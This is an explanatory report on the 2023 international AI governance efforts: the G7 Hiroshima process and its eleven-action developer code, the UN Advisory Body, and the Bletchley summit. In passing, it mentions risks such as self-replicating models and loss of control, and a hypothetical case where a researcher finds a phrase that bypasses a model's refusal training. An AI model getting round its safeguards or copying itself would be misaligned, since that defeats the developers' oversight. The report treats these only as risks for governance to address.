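# The G7 Hiroshima AI process, the other government AI initiatives of 2023, and the United Nations

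## What did governments and the UN set out to do about AI in 2023?

The Hiroshima AI process is an effort by the G7, a group of seven large, rich democracies, to develop international rules for artificial intelligence. The G7's leaders began it at their summit in Hiroshima, Japan, in May 2023. It was still running in May 2026, when the G7's digital ministers commended a revised version of the questionnaire that AI developers use to report on their own conduct. Also in 2023, Britain held a summit on AI safety, the United States collected promises from companies and then issued a presidential order, China proposed a governance initiative, and the European Union agreed on the outline of a binding law. The United Nations began its own process in October. Many of the same governments took part in several of these efforts, and it was still unclear at the end of the year how the efforts would fit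 together.

### Why 2023

Generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code on request, became a political subject after the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, UN Secretary-General António Guterres (2023) noted that ChatGPT had reached 100 million users in two months, while printed books had taken more than fifty years to become widely available across Europe. He also said that the creators of generative AI had themselves warned of catastrophic and even existential risks.

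Those warnings were very public. In March 2023 an open letter asked AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. In late May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that in the week of the Hiroshima summit OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, urged the US Congress to impose new rules. By July the Philippine News Agency's *UN holds first-ever talks on artificial intelligence* mentioned calls to slow AI development as familiar background.

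The G7's wording on generative AI grew more urgent over three weeks that spring. In their *Ministerial Declaration* (2023) of 30 April, the G7's digital ministers saw a need to take stock of the technology "in the near term" and planned discussions. In the G7's Hiroshima communiqué (2023) of 20 May, the leaders wanted to take stock "immediately" and told ministers to form a working group and hold the discussions by the end of the year. They explained that international governance of new digital technologies "has not necessarily kept pace". The communiqué covers subjects from grain exports to space debris, and the instruction takes up only a few lines of a paragraph that also deals with virtual worlds and quantum technology.

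### The bodies

The members of the G7 are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union also takes part. Six of the seven first met in 1975 to discuss the economic troubles that followed the oil crisis. According to the French Foreign Ministry's *France's action in the G7* (2026), the group has no legal existence and no permanent secretariat. One member chairs it each year, hosts the summit and supplies the resources for the year's work. Japan chaired it in 2023, followed by Italy, Canada and France, and the United States takes over in 2027. So the G7 can move quickly on a subject its chair cares about, but it has no staff to continue the work if the next chair is less interested. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Does the G7 Do?*, the seven countries made up about 45 percent of the world economy in 2025. The group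 also needs its members to agree, and the same article reports that the 2025 and 2026 summits both ended without a joint communiqué.

The G7 turned to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) for staff work on AI. The OECD was founded by treaty and has a permanent secretariat in Paris. Its *Members and partners* lists 38 member countries, whose ambassadors sit on a governing Council. Brazil, China, India, Indonesia and South Africa are "key partners", which join policy discussions without being members. In May 2019 the OECD's members adopted a set of AI principles, which the OECD describes as the first intergovernmental standard on AI. G7 ministers trace those principles to a discussion they started in 2016, so the two bodies had worked together on AI before Hiroshima. In 2023 the OECD sent G7 governments a questionnaire about generative AI and reported the answers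 in *G7 Hiroshima Process on Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. The digital ministers endorsed this stocktaking in the G7 statement of 7 September 2023.

Fourteen countries and the European Union founded the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence in 2020 to bring governments together with researchers, companies and civil society. Its experts run practical projects, and the G7 asked it for such projects in the Hiroshima communiqué. It had 29 members, according to Digital Watch's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence*, before it merged with the OECD's AI work in July 2024. The merged partnership began with 44 countries, according to the OECD (2024), and now has 46 and the European Union. To join, a country must adhere to the OECD's AI principles, show that it can nominate competent experts, pay €20,000 a year and get the consent of every existing member, according to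 the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*.

China belongs to none of these three, but it is in the G20, along with Brazil, India and Russia. The G20 comprises nineteen large economies, the European Union and the African Union. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, its member states account for roughly 85 percent of world output and two-thirds of the world's population. Like the G7, it works by agreement among leaders and ministers. In June 2019 its leaders endorsed AI principles drawn from the OECD's, so China and Russia have accepted language drafted by a mostly Western organisation.

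"The UN" can mean any of the United Nations' several organs. In the General Assembly, each of the 193 member states has one vote. The Security Council has fifteen members, five of which (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) have a permanent seat and a veto. The Council held its first meeting on AI on 18 July 2023. Britain convened the meeting and the British foreign secretary, James Cleverly, chaired it, according to the caption to UN Photo's *Security Council Meets on Artificial Intelligence*.

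The third organ is the Secretariat, the UN's permanent staff, which Guterres heads. The UN's AI process of 2023 came out of the Secretariat, without a vote of the member states. On 26 October Guterres appointed the High-level Advisory Body on AI (the UN Advisory Body), a group of 39 people from 33 countries. They served for a year in a personal capacity, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. Their recommendations therefore did not commit any government. A call for experts in August had drawn more than 1,800 nominees from 128 countries, according to the slides of the UN AI Advisory Body's *Governing AI for Humanity*. The office of the UN's technology envoy did the group's secretarial work and asked the OECD for comments on the group's first report, according to the OECD (2024).

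Britain's AI Safety Summit founded no organisation, but more summits followed. The Japanese Foreign Ministry's *AI Diplomacy* lists later ones in Seoul (2024), Paris (2025) and New Delhi (2026).

### What the different texts can bind anyone to do

Declarations and communiqués record what governments say they agree on. Examples are the Hiroshima communiqué and the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the EU agreed at the British summit. A government that later ignores such a text may be embarrassed but breaks no law. An OECD recommendation is not legally binding either, but it is a little firmer. According to JD Supra's *AI Watch*, it expresses a political commitment, and others may expect adhering countries to try to carry it out.

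On 30 October 2023 the G7 published the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, which it described as "voluntary guidance" for companies and other developers. The code uses the verb "commit" in places, but it contains no penalty, and the G7 has no inspectors. The G7 promised to develop ways of monitoring compliance later, allowed each jurisdiction to apply the code in its own way, and asked developers to follow it while governments worked out more lasting rules. Habuka and Socol de la Osa, in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, find that the code aligns closely with policies the G7's members already had, which probably helps to explain how seven governments with different legal traditions could agree on it within six months.

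Courts and regulators, by contrast, can enforce national law against a company. A state can set conditions for firms that operate or sell within its borders, but it has little power over others. The EU's AI Act, a law for all EU countries with fines for violators, was nearly finished in the autumn of 2023. A US executive order is weaker than a statute. The president uses it to direct federal agencies under powers granted by existing law, and a later president can revoke it.

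No treaty devoted to AI existed in 2023. A treaty binds only the states that ratify it, and it usually binds companies only after a state has written the treaty's terms into its own law.

General Assembly resolutions have political weight but are not binding (Guarino, 2024). The Security Council, however, can impose obligations on every UN member under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which covers threats to peace. AllAboutLaw's *Are UN resolutions legally enforceable?* gives the example of Resolution 1373 on counter-terrorism, adopted after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Any of the five permanent members could block such a resolution on AI. The Council debated AI in July 2023 but had no resolution up for a vote.

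Assembly resolutions are weak partly because of how they are drafted. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Soft law* observes that international organisations often choose vague terms to achieve consensus, and that this vagueness is one reason the texts create no obligations; a precise recommendation can have an effect even without legal force. The Assembly also has power over the UN's own institutions, which it used in August 2025 to set the terms for a scientific panel on AI and a regular meeting of all members on AI governance. In 2023 it had not yet adopted a resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI; the first came in March 2024.

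### The year in order

| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 29–30 April | The G7's digital ministers meet in Takasaki, Japan. They endorse a plan for interoperability, so that tools built for one country's AI rules also help to meet another's, and plan talks on generative AI |
| 20 May | The G7's leaders, in Hiroshima, tell ministers to establish the Hiroshima AI process |
| 7 June | Britain announces that it will host a summit on AI safety in the autumn |
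| 18 July | The UN Security Council debates AI for the first time; Guterres says that he is convening an advisory board |
| 21 July | Seven American AI companies make voluntary safety commitments at the White House |
| August | The UN calls for experts to serve on the board |
| 7 September | The G7's digital ministers endorse the OECD's stocktaking of generative AI |
| 18 October | China presents its Global AI Governance Initiative |
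| 26 October | Guterres appoints the UN Advisory Body |
| 30 October | The G7's leaders publish guiding principles and a voluntary code for developers of advanced AI |
| 30 October | President Joe Biden signs an executive order on AI |
| 1–2 November | Britain hosts the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park; the Bletchley Declaration appears on the first day |
| 8 November | The OECD revises its 2019 recommendation on AI |
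| 1 December | The G7's digital ministers endorse a policy framework that includes the code, according to Habuka and Socol de la Osa |
| 7–8 December | The UN AI Advisory Body meets in person for the first time, in New York |
| 8–9 December | Negotiators for the EU's governments and parliament reach a political agreement on the AI Act |
| 21 December | The UN Advisory Body publishes its interim report |

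Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a briefing written for the July debate, reports the British announcement of 7 June. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) records the revision of 8 November, and the United Nations' *UN AI Advisory Body calls for grounding artificial intelligence in universal principles* (2023) gives the date of the interim report.

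Four of these events fell within eight days. The UN formed its Advisory Body on a Thursday. The following Monday, the G7 published its code and Biden signed his order. VentureBeat's *To promote safe, secure, trustworthy AI, G7 introduces voluntary code of conduct* noted the coincidence at the time. The British summit opened that Wednesday. The organisers were well aware of one another, and the G7 leaders ended their statement of 30 October 2023 by saying that they looked forward to the meeting in Britain.

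The UN acted first that week, four days before the G7 and the United States, but it had only named the members of its expert group. The G7 and the United States released finished texts, and Britain had one by Wednesday. By the time the UN's experts first met in New York in December, G7 ministers had already endorsed the framework around their code.

UN representatives attended the G7 ministers' meeting in April, and the ministers promised to contribute to the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital policy that the UN was preparing for 2024. But the G7 gave the UN no part in its work on generative AI, for which it named the OECD and the Global Partnership as its partners in April, May and October.

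Guterres took this up in person on the second day at Bletchley. In *Secretary-General's Statement at the UK AI Safety Summit*, Guterres (2023) said his Advisory Body would consider how to "link and coordinate" with initiatives already under way, and he named those of the EU and the G7's Hiroshima process. He then placed the same body "at the centre of a global network". These roles differ, because a coordinator connects the other forums' work as it stands, while a centre needs the other forums to organise themselves around it. Guterres did not say which role he meant, or why governments that already had their own texts should accept either. This leaves the question of how a UN process open to every state should link with the work that smaller groups of states have already begun.

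## What did the G7 Hiroshima AI process produce?

By the end of 2023 the Hiroshima AI process had produced an OECD report on generative AI, guiding principles, the G7 code and a programme of joint projects. On 1 December the G7's digital ministers combined the four as the Hiroshima AI Process Comprehensive Policy Framework. The code contains the most detailed instructions for companies, although the G7's spring texts do not mention a code.

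### The spring mandate

In April 2023 the G7's digital ministers were mainly trying to keep their countries' AI rules compatible. In their declaration of 30 April, they accepted that policy instruments "may vary across G7 members" and looked to shared tools, such as technical standards and auditing methods, to bridge the differences. For example, if an auditor in Canada checks a start-up's system against an international standard that regulators in Japan and Italy also recognise, the start-up may not have to repeat all the work for those countries.

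The G7 attached a modest five-point action plan on interoperability, with no deadlines or budget. The ministers would publicise the work on international AI standards and help more people take part in it. They planned a workshop on risk assessment, auditing and possible certification schemes. They also welcomed work on ways to measure whether AI is trustworthy, together with the OECD, the Global Partnership and UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. The plan mentions developing countries as possible adopters of the OECD's AI principles.

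The leaders discussed AI at a working lunch on 19 May, which lasted about 80 minutes and also covered the world economy and trade, according to Japan's Cabinet Office's *Ｇ７広島サミット* (2023). The next day's communiqué suggested five topics for the ministers' talks: governance, intellectual property, transparency, disinformation and responsible use. These came almost word for word from the ministers' April list. Accounts of the deadline differ slightly. The Washington think tank CSIS, in *The Path to Trustworthy AI*, expected the process to start by the end of the year. In the Cabinet Office's account, the ministers were to report results by then, a deadline they met.

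In April the G7 ministers wanted "private sector-led" processes for writing technical standards. In May the G7 leaders dropped that phrase and added that work on standards should respect "legally binding frameworks". They gave no reason, but the change would have suited the EU, which was then negotiating a binding law.

### The summer questionnaire and the September draft

OECD staff wrote up the G7 governments' answers to a questionnaire in July and August. The ministers used this write-up to list key concerns: transparency, disinformation, intellectual property, privacy, fairness, and security and safety. They also listed areas where generative AI could help, such as productivity, healthcare and the climate.

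Canada's privacy commissioner told parliament on 25 October that disinformation worried the G7 governments most and that privacy came third (openparliament.ca, 2023). In other remarks on openparliament.ca, the commissioner also mentioned copyright, which apparently came second, and bias. Asia News Network's *G7 agrees on AI-related guidelines at ministerial meeting* reports that "false information and manipulation of public opinion" also topped a Japanese government survey of G7 countries. The United States, Taiwan and the European Parliament all had elections coming in 2024.

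The OECD described the results as a snapshot of the first half of 2023. The ranking reflects the opinions of a handful of governments, so it is good evidence of what they wanted to discuss but weak evidence of which harms were most serious.

The ministers met online for one hour on 7 September, with Japan's communications minister, Matsumoto Takeaki, in the chair. The Japanese Cabinet Office's summary, *Ｇ７広島AIプロセス 閣僚級会合の概要* (2023), describes the outcome as interim, but the plan for a code for developers appeared at this meeting. In the G7's statement of 7 September 2023, the ministers called such a code "one of the most urgent priorities for global society". They listed ten draft items for a set of guiding principles and planned to build the code on those. They had not decided what to do about copyright and data protection, which they promised to "continue to consider".

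Seven American AI companies had made their voluntary commitments at the White House in July, between the leaders' mandate and this meeting. In *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*, the American developer Inflection AI described the code as building on those commitments and making them operate globally. That suggests the commitments were one model for the code, though the G7's own statements do not mention them.

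### From ten items to eleven

In October the European Commission ran a public survey on the draft principles, which by then numbered eleven. The survey closed on 20 October, and the Commission planned to use the answers to help form the EU's position in the talks, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *Commission gathers views on G7 Guiding Principles on generative Artificial Intelligence*. The leaders published the final texts ten days after the survey closed, so the answers could only have affected the last stage of the negotiation.

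The principles and the code came out on 30 October. They share eleven headings, which the code explains in more detail than the principles do. The negotiators changed almost every item between the September draft and the final version.

| No. | Draft of 7 September | Final text of 30 October |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Take safety measures and consider societal risks before release | Identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout development and after release |
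| 2 | Endeavour to find and reduce vulnerabilities after release | Find and reduce them, along with incidents and patterns of misuse where appropriate |
| 3 | Report publicly on models' capabilities, limitations and suitable uses | The same for AI systems, with accountability as a further aim |
| 4 | Work towards sharing information with governments, civil society and academia | The same, with industry and the reporting of incidents added |
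| 5 | Develop and disclose risk management plans and governance policies | Develop, implement and disclose them |
| 6 | Invest in security controls, including against insiders | Invest in and implement them, including physical security |
| 7 | Develop and deploy watermarks or other ways to identify AI-generated content | The same, but where technically feasible |
| 8 | Prioritise research on societal, environmental and safety risks | Prioritise research on societal, safety and security risks |
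| 9 | Prioritise AI that addresses the climate crisis, health or education | Almost identical |
| 10 | Advance technical standards and align with them | Advance them and, where appropriate, adopt them |
| 11 | No such item | Take care over input data; protect personal data and intellectual property |

Some edits made the text firmer. Developers should now implement their risk policies as well as write them, and the word "endeavor" was removed from the item on vulnerabilities. Other edits gave developers more discretion, especially on watermarks and standards. The new eleventh item covered copyright and privacy, which the ministers had left open in September.

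The G7 dropped "environmental" from the research item and added "security". However, the code's detailed text under the heading of action 8 still includes "environmental and climate impacts" among the risks that developers should manage.

### The December framework

In their statement of 30 October, the G7 leaders told ministers to finish the wider framework by the end of the year and to consult governments, researchers, companies and civil society, including in countries outside the group. The ministers met online again on 1 December and endorsed the framework.

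The first part of the framework is the OECD's report, which gives background to the rest. The code is another part, unchanged from October. In October the G7 had addressed the principles to organisations that develop advanced AI systems. In their statement of 1 December 2023, the G7 ministers extended them to "all AI actors", including businesses that build products on someone else's model and the people who use those products. These actors should apply the eleven principles where relevant, since some make sense only for a developer. For instance, a hospital that buys access to a chatbot cannot guard the model's inner workings, but it can watch for misuse and report problems. The ministers added that users of open-source advanced AI are not exempt.

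They also wrote a twelfth principle for all AI actors, a mild one that mostly concerns education. These actors should look for ways to improve their own knowledge of AI and, where appropriate, other people's, including knowledge of how advanced systems can worsen risks such as disinformation. They should also cooperate and share information about new risks and vulnerabilities.

Joint projects make up the remaining part. The main one was the Global Challenge on Trust in the Age of Generative AI, a scheme to propose and test ways to counter disinformation. The ministers also expected projects from the Global Partnership's new centre in Tokyo.

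The framework came with a work plan for 2024. The ministers wanted more governments to support the texts, and this effort led to the Friends Group of supporting countries. They also wanted more developers to commit to the code, and they planned a website listing the organisations that had done so. On 6 December the G7's leaders reaffirmed their commitment to inclusive international talks and to interoperability, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published G7 Leaders' Statement on commitment to advancing international discussions*.

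The ministers wrote that the framework "shows that democracies can act quickly". The leaders did publish the code 163 days after they asked for talks, but a voluntary text is much easier to agree on than a law. The EU, which is also made up of democracies, had been working on its AI Act since 2021. The ministers also called the framework the "first successful" one of its kind, but they wrote this a month after the code came out, before anyone could know whether developers would follow it.

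### What each action asks of a developer

**Risk work before and after release (actions 1, 2 and 5).** Under action 1, the longest, developers should test a system at several points, above all before release, using both their own staff and independent outsiders. One method is red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. The tests should take place in a secure environment, and developers should keep records that let someone trace the data, processes and decisions behind a system.

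The G7 then lists seven kinds of risk for developers to consider "as appropriate":

- help with making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- offensive hacking abilities;
- dangers to health and safety, such as control of physical equipment or interference with critical infrastructure;
- models that copy themselves or train other models;
- harm to individuals and communities, such as bias or breaches of privacy law;
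- threats to democratic values and human rights, including disinformation;
- a chain reaction that could affect a whole city, field of activity or community.

The code lists disinformation, the governments' greatest worry in the summer, sixth of seven dangers, after several that the ministers' September list covers with the words "security and safety". The order may not mean anything, since the G7 does not rank the seven, but the code gives much more space to extreme risks than the earlier texts did.

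Under action 2, developers should watch for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after release, and act on what they find. The G7 encourages them to reward outsiders who report flaws, as many software companies already do. Under action 5, developers should have written policies for managing risk, update them regularly and train their staff in them. They should also publish their governance policies and, where appropriate, their privacy policies, including how they treat the prompts users type in.

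**Reporting and information sharing (actions 3 and 4).** Developers should publish a transparency report for every significant new release. The report should cover the system's important limitations, its likely effects on society, the results of red-teaming, and the tests they ran for safety, security and human rights risks. It should be clear enough for customers to interpret the system's output and use it properly.

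Under Action 4, developers should tell other developers, governments, researchers and the public what has gone wrong or might go wrong. This includes dangerous capabilities, intended or not, and attempts to get around a system's safeguards. Developers should also set up or join bodies for sharing standards and good practice. The G7 wants all this to respect intellectual property, which gives companies a reason to withhold some information. Action 4 does not define an incident, name an office to receive reports or set a deadline for reporting.

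**Security (action 6).** Much of this action concerns model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer's permission. To prevent theft and "unsanctioned release", developers should, under the code, keep the weights in a secure environment with limited access, review their defences regularly and run a programme to detect threats from their own employees. A company that chooses to publish its weights, as makers of open models do, does not obviously go against this action.

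**Content marking (action 7).** Where technically feasible, developers should mark AI-generated content with information identifying the service or model that created it, but they need not identify the user. They should also try to offer tools that let people check whether a given picture or text came from their system. The G7 also encourages labels and disclaimers so that people know when they are dealing with an AI.

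Actions 8 and 9 concern research priorities. Under action 8, developers "commit" to research on safety and trustworthiness and to investing in tools that reduce risk. The G7 suggests research subjects ranging from the protection of children to information manipulation. Action 9 covers using AI to address the climate crisis, health and education, in support of the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, as well as educating students and workers. These actions are hard to check. The G7 doesn't specify a share of budget or computing power, so a company can publicly claim to "prioritize" climate research while spending very little on it.

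**Standards (action 10).** The G7 encourages developers to help write international technical standards and to use them where appropriate. The action mentions watermarks, testing methods, cybersecurity and public reporting. Of the code's actions, this one comes closest to the April interoperability plan.

**Data and intellectual property (action 11).** This action is also weakly worded. The G7 encourages developers to manage the quality of their training data to reduce harmful bias. It suggests training methods that protect privacy, and tests to ensure a system does not reveal confidential data. On copyright, it encourages "appropriate safeguards" and leaves the details to developers. They do not have to publish a list of the works they trained on or pay the authors, unless national law requires it.

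### A company about to release a model

A hypothetical company in Toronto has trained a model to write software and make images, and plans to release it in six weeks. Its engineers have tested the model for bias and factual errors. To follow the G7 code of conduct, they should also assess the other risks the G7 lists and bring in outside testers. These testers might discover that the model can find security flaws in widely used programs and write code to exploit them.

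The code does not determine whether the company can release the model. The G7 put offensive hacking on its list but noted that such abilities can also serve defence and "might be appropriate to include in a system". The company could train the model to refuse requests for working attacks, offer the full version only to security firms it has vetted, or delay the launch, and it could defend any of these as appropriate mitigation. It should record the tests and the remedy it chooses in its technical documentation.

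Before the launch, the company should also check how many employees can access the model's weights. It should mark the images the model generates if it has a reliable way to do so.

On the day of the launch, the company publishes a transparency report. The report should include the red-teaming results, but a full account of the hacking tests could help attackers. Action 4 partly solves this problem by letting the company publish a summary and send sensitive details to the authorities or other developers. The company again decides how much to share with whom.

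Three weeks later an outside researcher finds a phrase that bypasses the model's refusal training. Under the code, the company should fix the flaw, record it and warn others in the industry. A company that took the code seriously would probably do all this within days, but another could wait for months, and the G7 would have no procedure for hearing a complaint about it.

### What the code leaves open

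The code applies to "the most advanced AI systems", but the G7 sets no threshold of computing power, ability or number of users to define them, so a developer can decide for itself that the code does not cover its model. The advantage of the loose wording is that the G7 does not need to revise it each time models improve.

The G7 also set no threshold for danger. The nearest thing to a prohibition is in the preamble, where the G7 tells organisations not to develop or deploy systems in ways that "pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights". It does not say how to measure a substantial risk or who decides, so the company and its critics in the Toronto example could both cite the preamble in their favour.

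The monitoring the G7 had promised took the form of the Reporting framework, an OECD questionnaire for developers. It opened in February 2025, according to *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*.

Jurisdictions have wide freedom in how they apply the actions. In September the ministers said the options ranged from legal frameworks to voluntary commitments, so one country can write an action into law while another treats it as advice. This limits how much the code can improve interoperability. A company that follows all eleven actions has no assurance that any regulator will count this towards its legal duties, and action 11 includes a reminder to comply with the applicable law. The G7's members gained a common set of headings, which may make their rules easier to compare, but they did not agree to recognise one another's checks.

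The code is still fairly concrete compared with other international texts on AI. *Securing the Future of GenAI* (2024) credits it with being more specific than many sets of AI principles about who is responsible and what they should do. The paper connects this with companies' quick response, and quotes Anthropic's November 2023 promise that the code would "inform our development and deployment practices". *AI for Good*, from the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, is more cautious. It credits the code with allowing flexibility and innovation, but notes that much depends on whether companies and governments are willing to adopt and enforce it. Both judgements seem right, because the code gives willing developers plenty to do, but the phrase "as appropriate" lets reluctant ones avoid most of what they don't want to do.

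The G7 called the code a "living document" and promised to update it as necessary. *Documents of Achievement*, published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications on the official website, carries the October 2023 text. In June 2026, the ministry was still recruiting companies to report on their conduct and published a guide for them, *広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き* (2026).

### The UN in the G7's texts

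The UN had a small part in the process. In September the ministers named UNESCO, the OECD and the Global Partnership as possible partners for joint projects, and in December they credited UNESCO with helping to advance the Global Challenge, a practical project on disinformation. The code also draws on earlier UN work, referring companies to the Sustainable Development Goals and the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights.

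In the work plan's one sentence on the UN as a whole, the G7 ministers said they would coordinate more closely with one another to advance their shared vision of AI in international forums, "including at the OECD, GPAI [the Global Partnership], and the United Nations". The UN was thus one of the places where the G7 would promote a text it had already written. The ministers did not mention the UN Advisory Body, which Guterres had appointed five weeks earlier, or offer the UN a role in revising the code.

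## What did the British AI Safety Summit agree?

Two days after the G7 published its code, Britain opened the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, north of London. About 150 people attended over the two days, including ministers, company executives, academics and campaigners, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Twenty-one countries from outside the G7 took part, including China, India, Brazil and Kenya. The week produced several texts and projects, not all with the same supporters.

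| Output | Date in 2023 | Who was behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Company safety policies | 27 October | Seven AI developers, each for itself |
| Bletchley Declaration | 1 November | 28 countries, including China, and the EU |
| Plan for testing new models | 2 November | Ten countries and the EU, without China, and ten companies |
| Report on the science of frontier AI | 2 November | All the countries represented; Britain commissioned it |
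| AI Safety Institute | 2 November | Britain alone |
| Chair's Summary | 2 November | Britain, as host |

### Why Britain chose frontier AI

Britain had published five objectives for the summit on 4 September:

- a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI and of the need to act;
- a process for international cooperation on frontier AI safety;
- measures that individual organisations should take;
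- subjects for joint safety research, such as testing models and writing new standards;
- a demonstration of how safe development would let people use AI for good.

The organisers used "frontier AI" to mean general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable of the day. In 2023 these were mainly the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Bard. A UK government discussion paper published before the summit left out powerful but specialised systems, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

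The organisers concentrated on two dangers, which they described in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction for participants. One was misuse, such as using a model to help plan a biological or cyber attack. The other was loss of control, in which an advanced system does not act in line with human values and intentions. The introduction also mentions misinformation, bias and mass automation, but Britain thought existing international processes and national governments could best deal with those. It wanted the summit to add to the work of the OECD, the Global Partnership, the Council of Europe and the Hiroshima AI process without repeating it. It also wanted a small meeting, at first of around 100 people, because it thought a focused discussion would achieve more.

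This division of labour was only partial, because the G7 code also covers weapons, hacking and models that copy themselves, the same risks that Britain had picked out. But Britain invited a different group of countries. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* notes that the summit combined a narrow subject with a broad range of countries, from every region and income group.

### The dispute over the focus

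More than 100 organisations and experts objected in an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, two days before the summit. They included Amnesty International, the American and British trade union federations and the browser maker Mozilla. According to *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023), the signatories complained that the meeting dwelt on remote "existential risks" while people were already losing jobs because of an algorithm, or being refused fair treatment on a loan because of their postcode. They also objected that the companies building frontier systems would attend and help shape the rules without most of the workers and communities affected by AI.

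On the summit's opening day, the American vice president, Kamala Harris, made a similar argument about risk in a speech at the US embassy in London. In *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Harris (2023) agreed that AI-assisted cyberattacks and bioweapons demanded global action. She then suggested that when a faulty algorithm throws an elderly man off his healthcare plan, that is also "existential for him". She argued that AI safety had to cover the "full spectrum" of risk.

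Other critics disliked the word "frontier". Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* reports that Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, called it an undefinable, moving target that left existing models out of regulation. Strait wrote this in July, when four AI companies were using a definition that covered only models exceeding the best existing ones. The British definition also includes models that match the best, so it did cover the leading products of 2023. But the target still moves, because a model drops out of the definition once better ones appear, even if millions of people go on using it.

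Sunak had given his own reasons a week earlier in Sunak (2023), *Prime Minister's speech on AI*. He conceded that the most extreme risks were uncertain and unlikely, and that some experts thought they would never materialise. But he thought leaders had to act because the consequences would be so serious and so many developers had warned of them. This is a reasonable argument for holding a meeting on frontier AI, but it doesn't answer the complaint about who was invited. A trade unionist might well have had something useful to contribute on either subject.

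At the summit, participants disagreed about which risks to address first, and many wanted governments to tackle present and future harms together. Britain recorded in the Chair's Summary that work on one did not rule out work on the other.

### The dispute over inviting China

Britain's foreign secretary, James Cleverly, confirmed China's invitation in September. He argued that Britain could not keep its public safe if it excluded one of the leading AI nations, HuffPost UK reported. Sunak said there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without at least trying to engage all the leading powers.

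Some of the strongest opposition to inviting China came from Rishi Sunak's own party. According to *Liz Truss 'deeply disturbed' by Sunak's invitation to China* (Forrest and Devlin, 2023), the former prime minister Liz Truss said that the Chinese state used technology to oppress millions of people and saw AI as a means of control. She did not expect it to abide by anything agreed at such a summit. Iain Duncan Smith, a former party leader, thought that engaging with China made Britain look weak. Bob Seely, another Conservative critic of China, broadly supported the invitation. He accepted that Chinese officials might learn what everyone else was doing and then go their own way, but he did not want to shut them out before talks had begun.

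There was also an institutional argument for inviting China. In *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?*, a discussion written up by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, several participants thought the summit might be a rare chance to include China, which was likely to be left out of talks at the G7 and the OECD. They expected China to be more inclined to reject principles that Western states had begun to write without it. One participant disagreed and opposed the invitation. Britain also had its own motive for the invitation. With several G7 leaders planning to stay away, Chinese participation would make the summit more significant and help Britain's claim to a leading role, as Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) pointed out.

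China sent Wu Zhaohui, its vice minister of science and technology. He told the opening session that countries of every size had equal rights to develop and use AI, Reuters reported, and he offered to contribute to an international mechanism with global participation. The Chinese delegation also wanted developing countries to have a greater say, according to Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* (2023). Two weeks earlier, the United States had tightened its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China. In Henshall and Gordon (2023), *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*, Bill Drexel, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, took the remark about equal rights as an allusion to those restrictions.

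China's part in the second day is less clear. AFP reported in Prothom Alo that Britain had not invited China to the more sensitive discussions that day. The next day, the Chinese science ministry said that Wu had attended a ministerial meeting on the second day, according to Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting Even Though UK Did Not Acknowledge*. He was not on Britain's list of "like-minded" participants or in the group photograph. Britain's deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, had said that China's presence might not be appropriate at some sessions, and Britain declined to discuss individual countries' attendance. China probably attended part of the day, but it did not support the resulting plan for testing models, and the ministry would not say why.

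Sunak said afterwards that those who had opposed inviting China, and those who had thought it would never agree to anything, "were wrong". The second group was clearly wrong. Truss's prediction is harder to judge, because the text China signed contains very few commitments that a government could break.

### What the Bletchley Declaration says about danger

In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, the attending governments wrote that the most significant capabilities of frontier models had "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". The declaration uses the word "catastrophic" only once, and does not estimate how likely such harm is or when it might happen.

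The governments gave two possible causes, "intentional misuse" and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The second means, roughly, that a system does something other than what people wanted from it. That wording is milder than "loss of control", the phrase in Britain's own introduction, and the declaration does not mention human extinction, which Sunak had raised in his speech a week earlier. The governments were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about frontier systems making disinformation worse. They said these models' capabilities were hard to predict because nobody fully understood them.

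The declaration states that developers of frontier AI have a "particularly strong responsibility" for ensuring safety, including through testing. But the governments only "encourage" them to be transparent about their plans for measuring and reducing harmful capabilities. The declaration sets no threshold at which a developer should stop, and no deadline except a promise to meet again in 2024.

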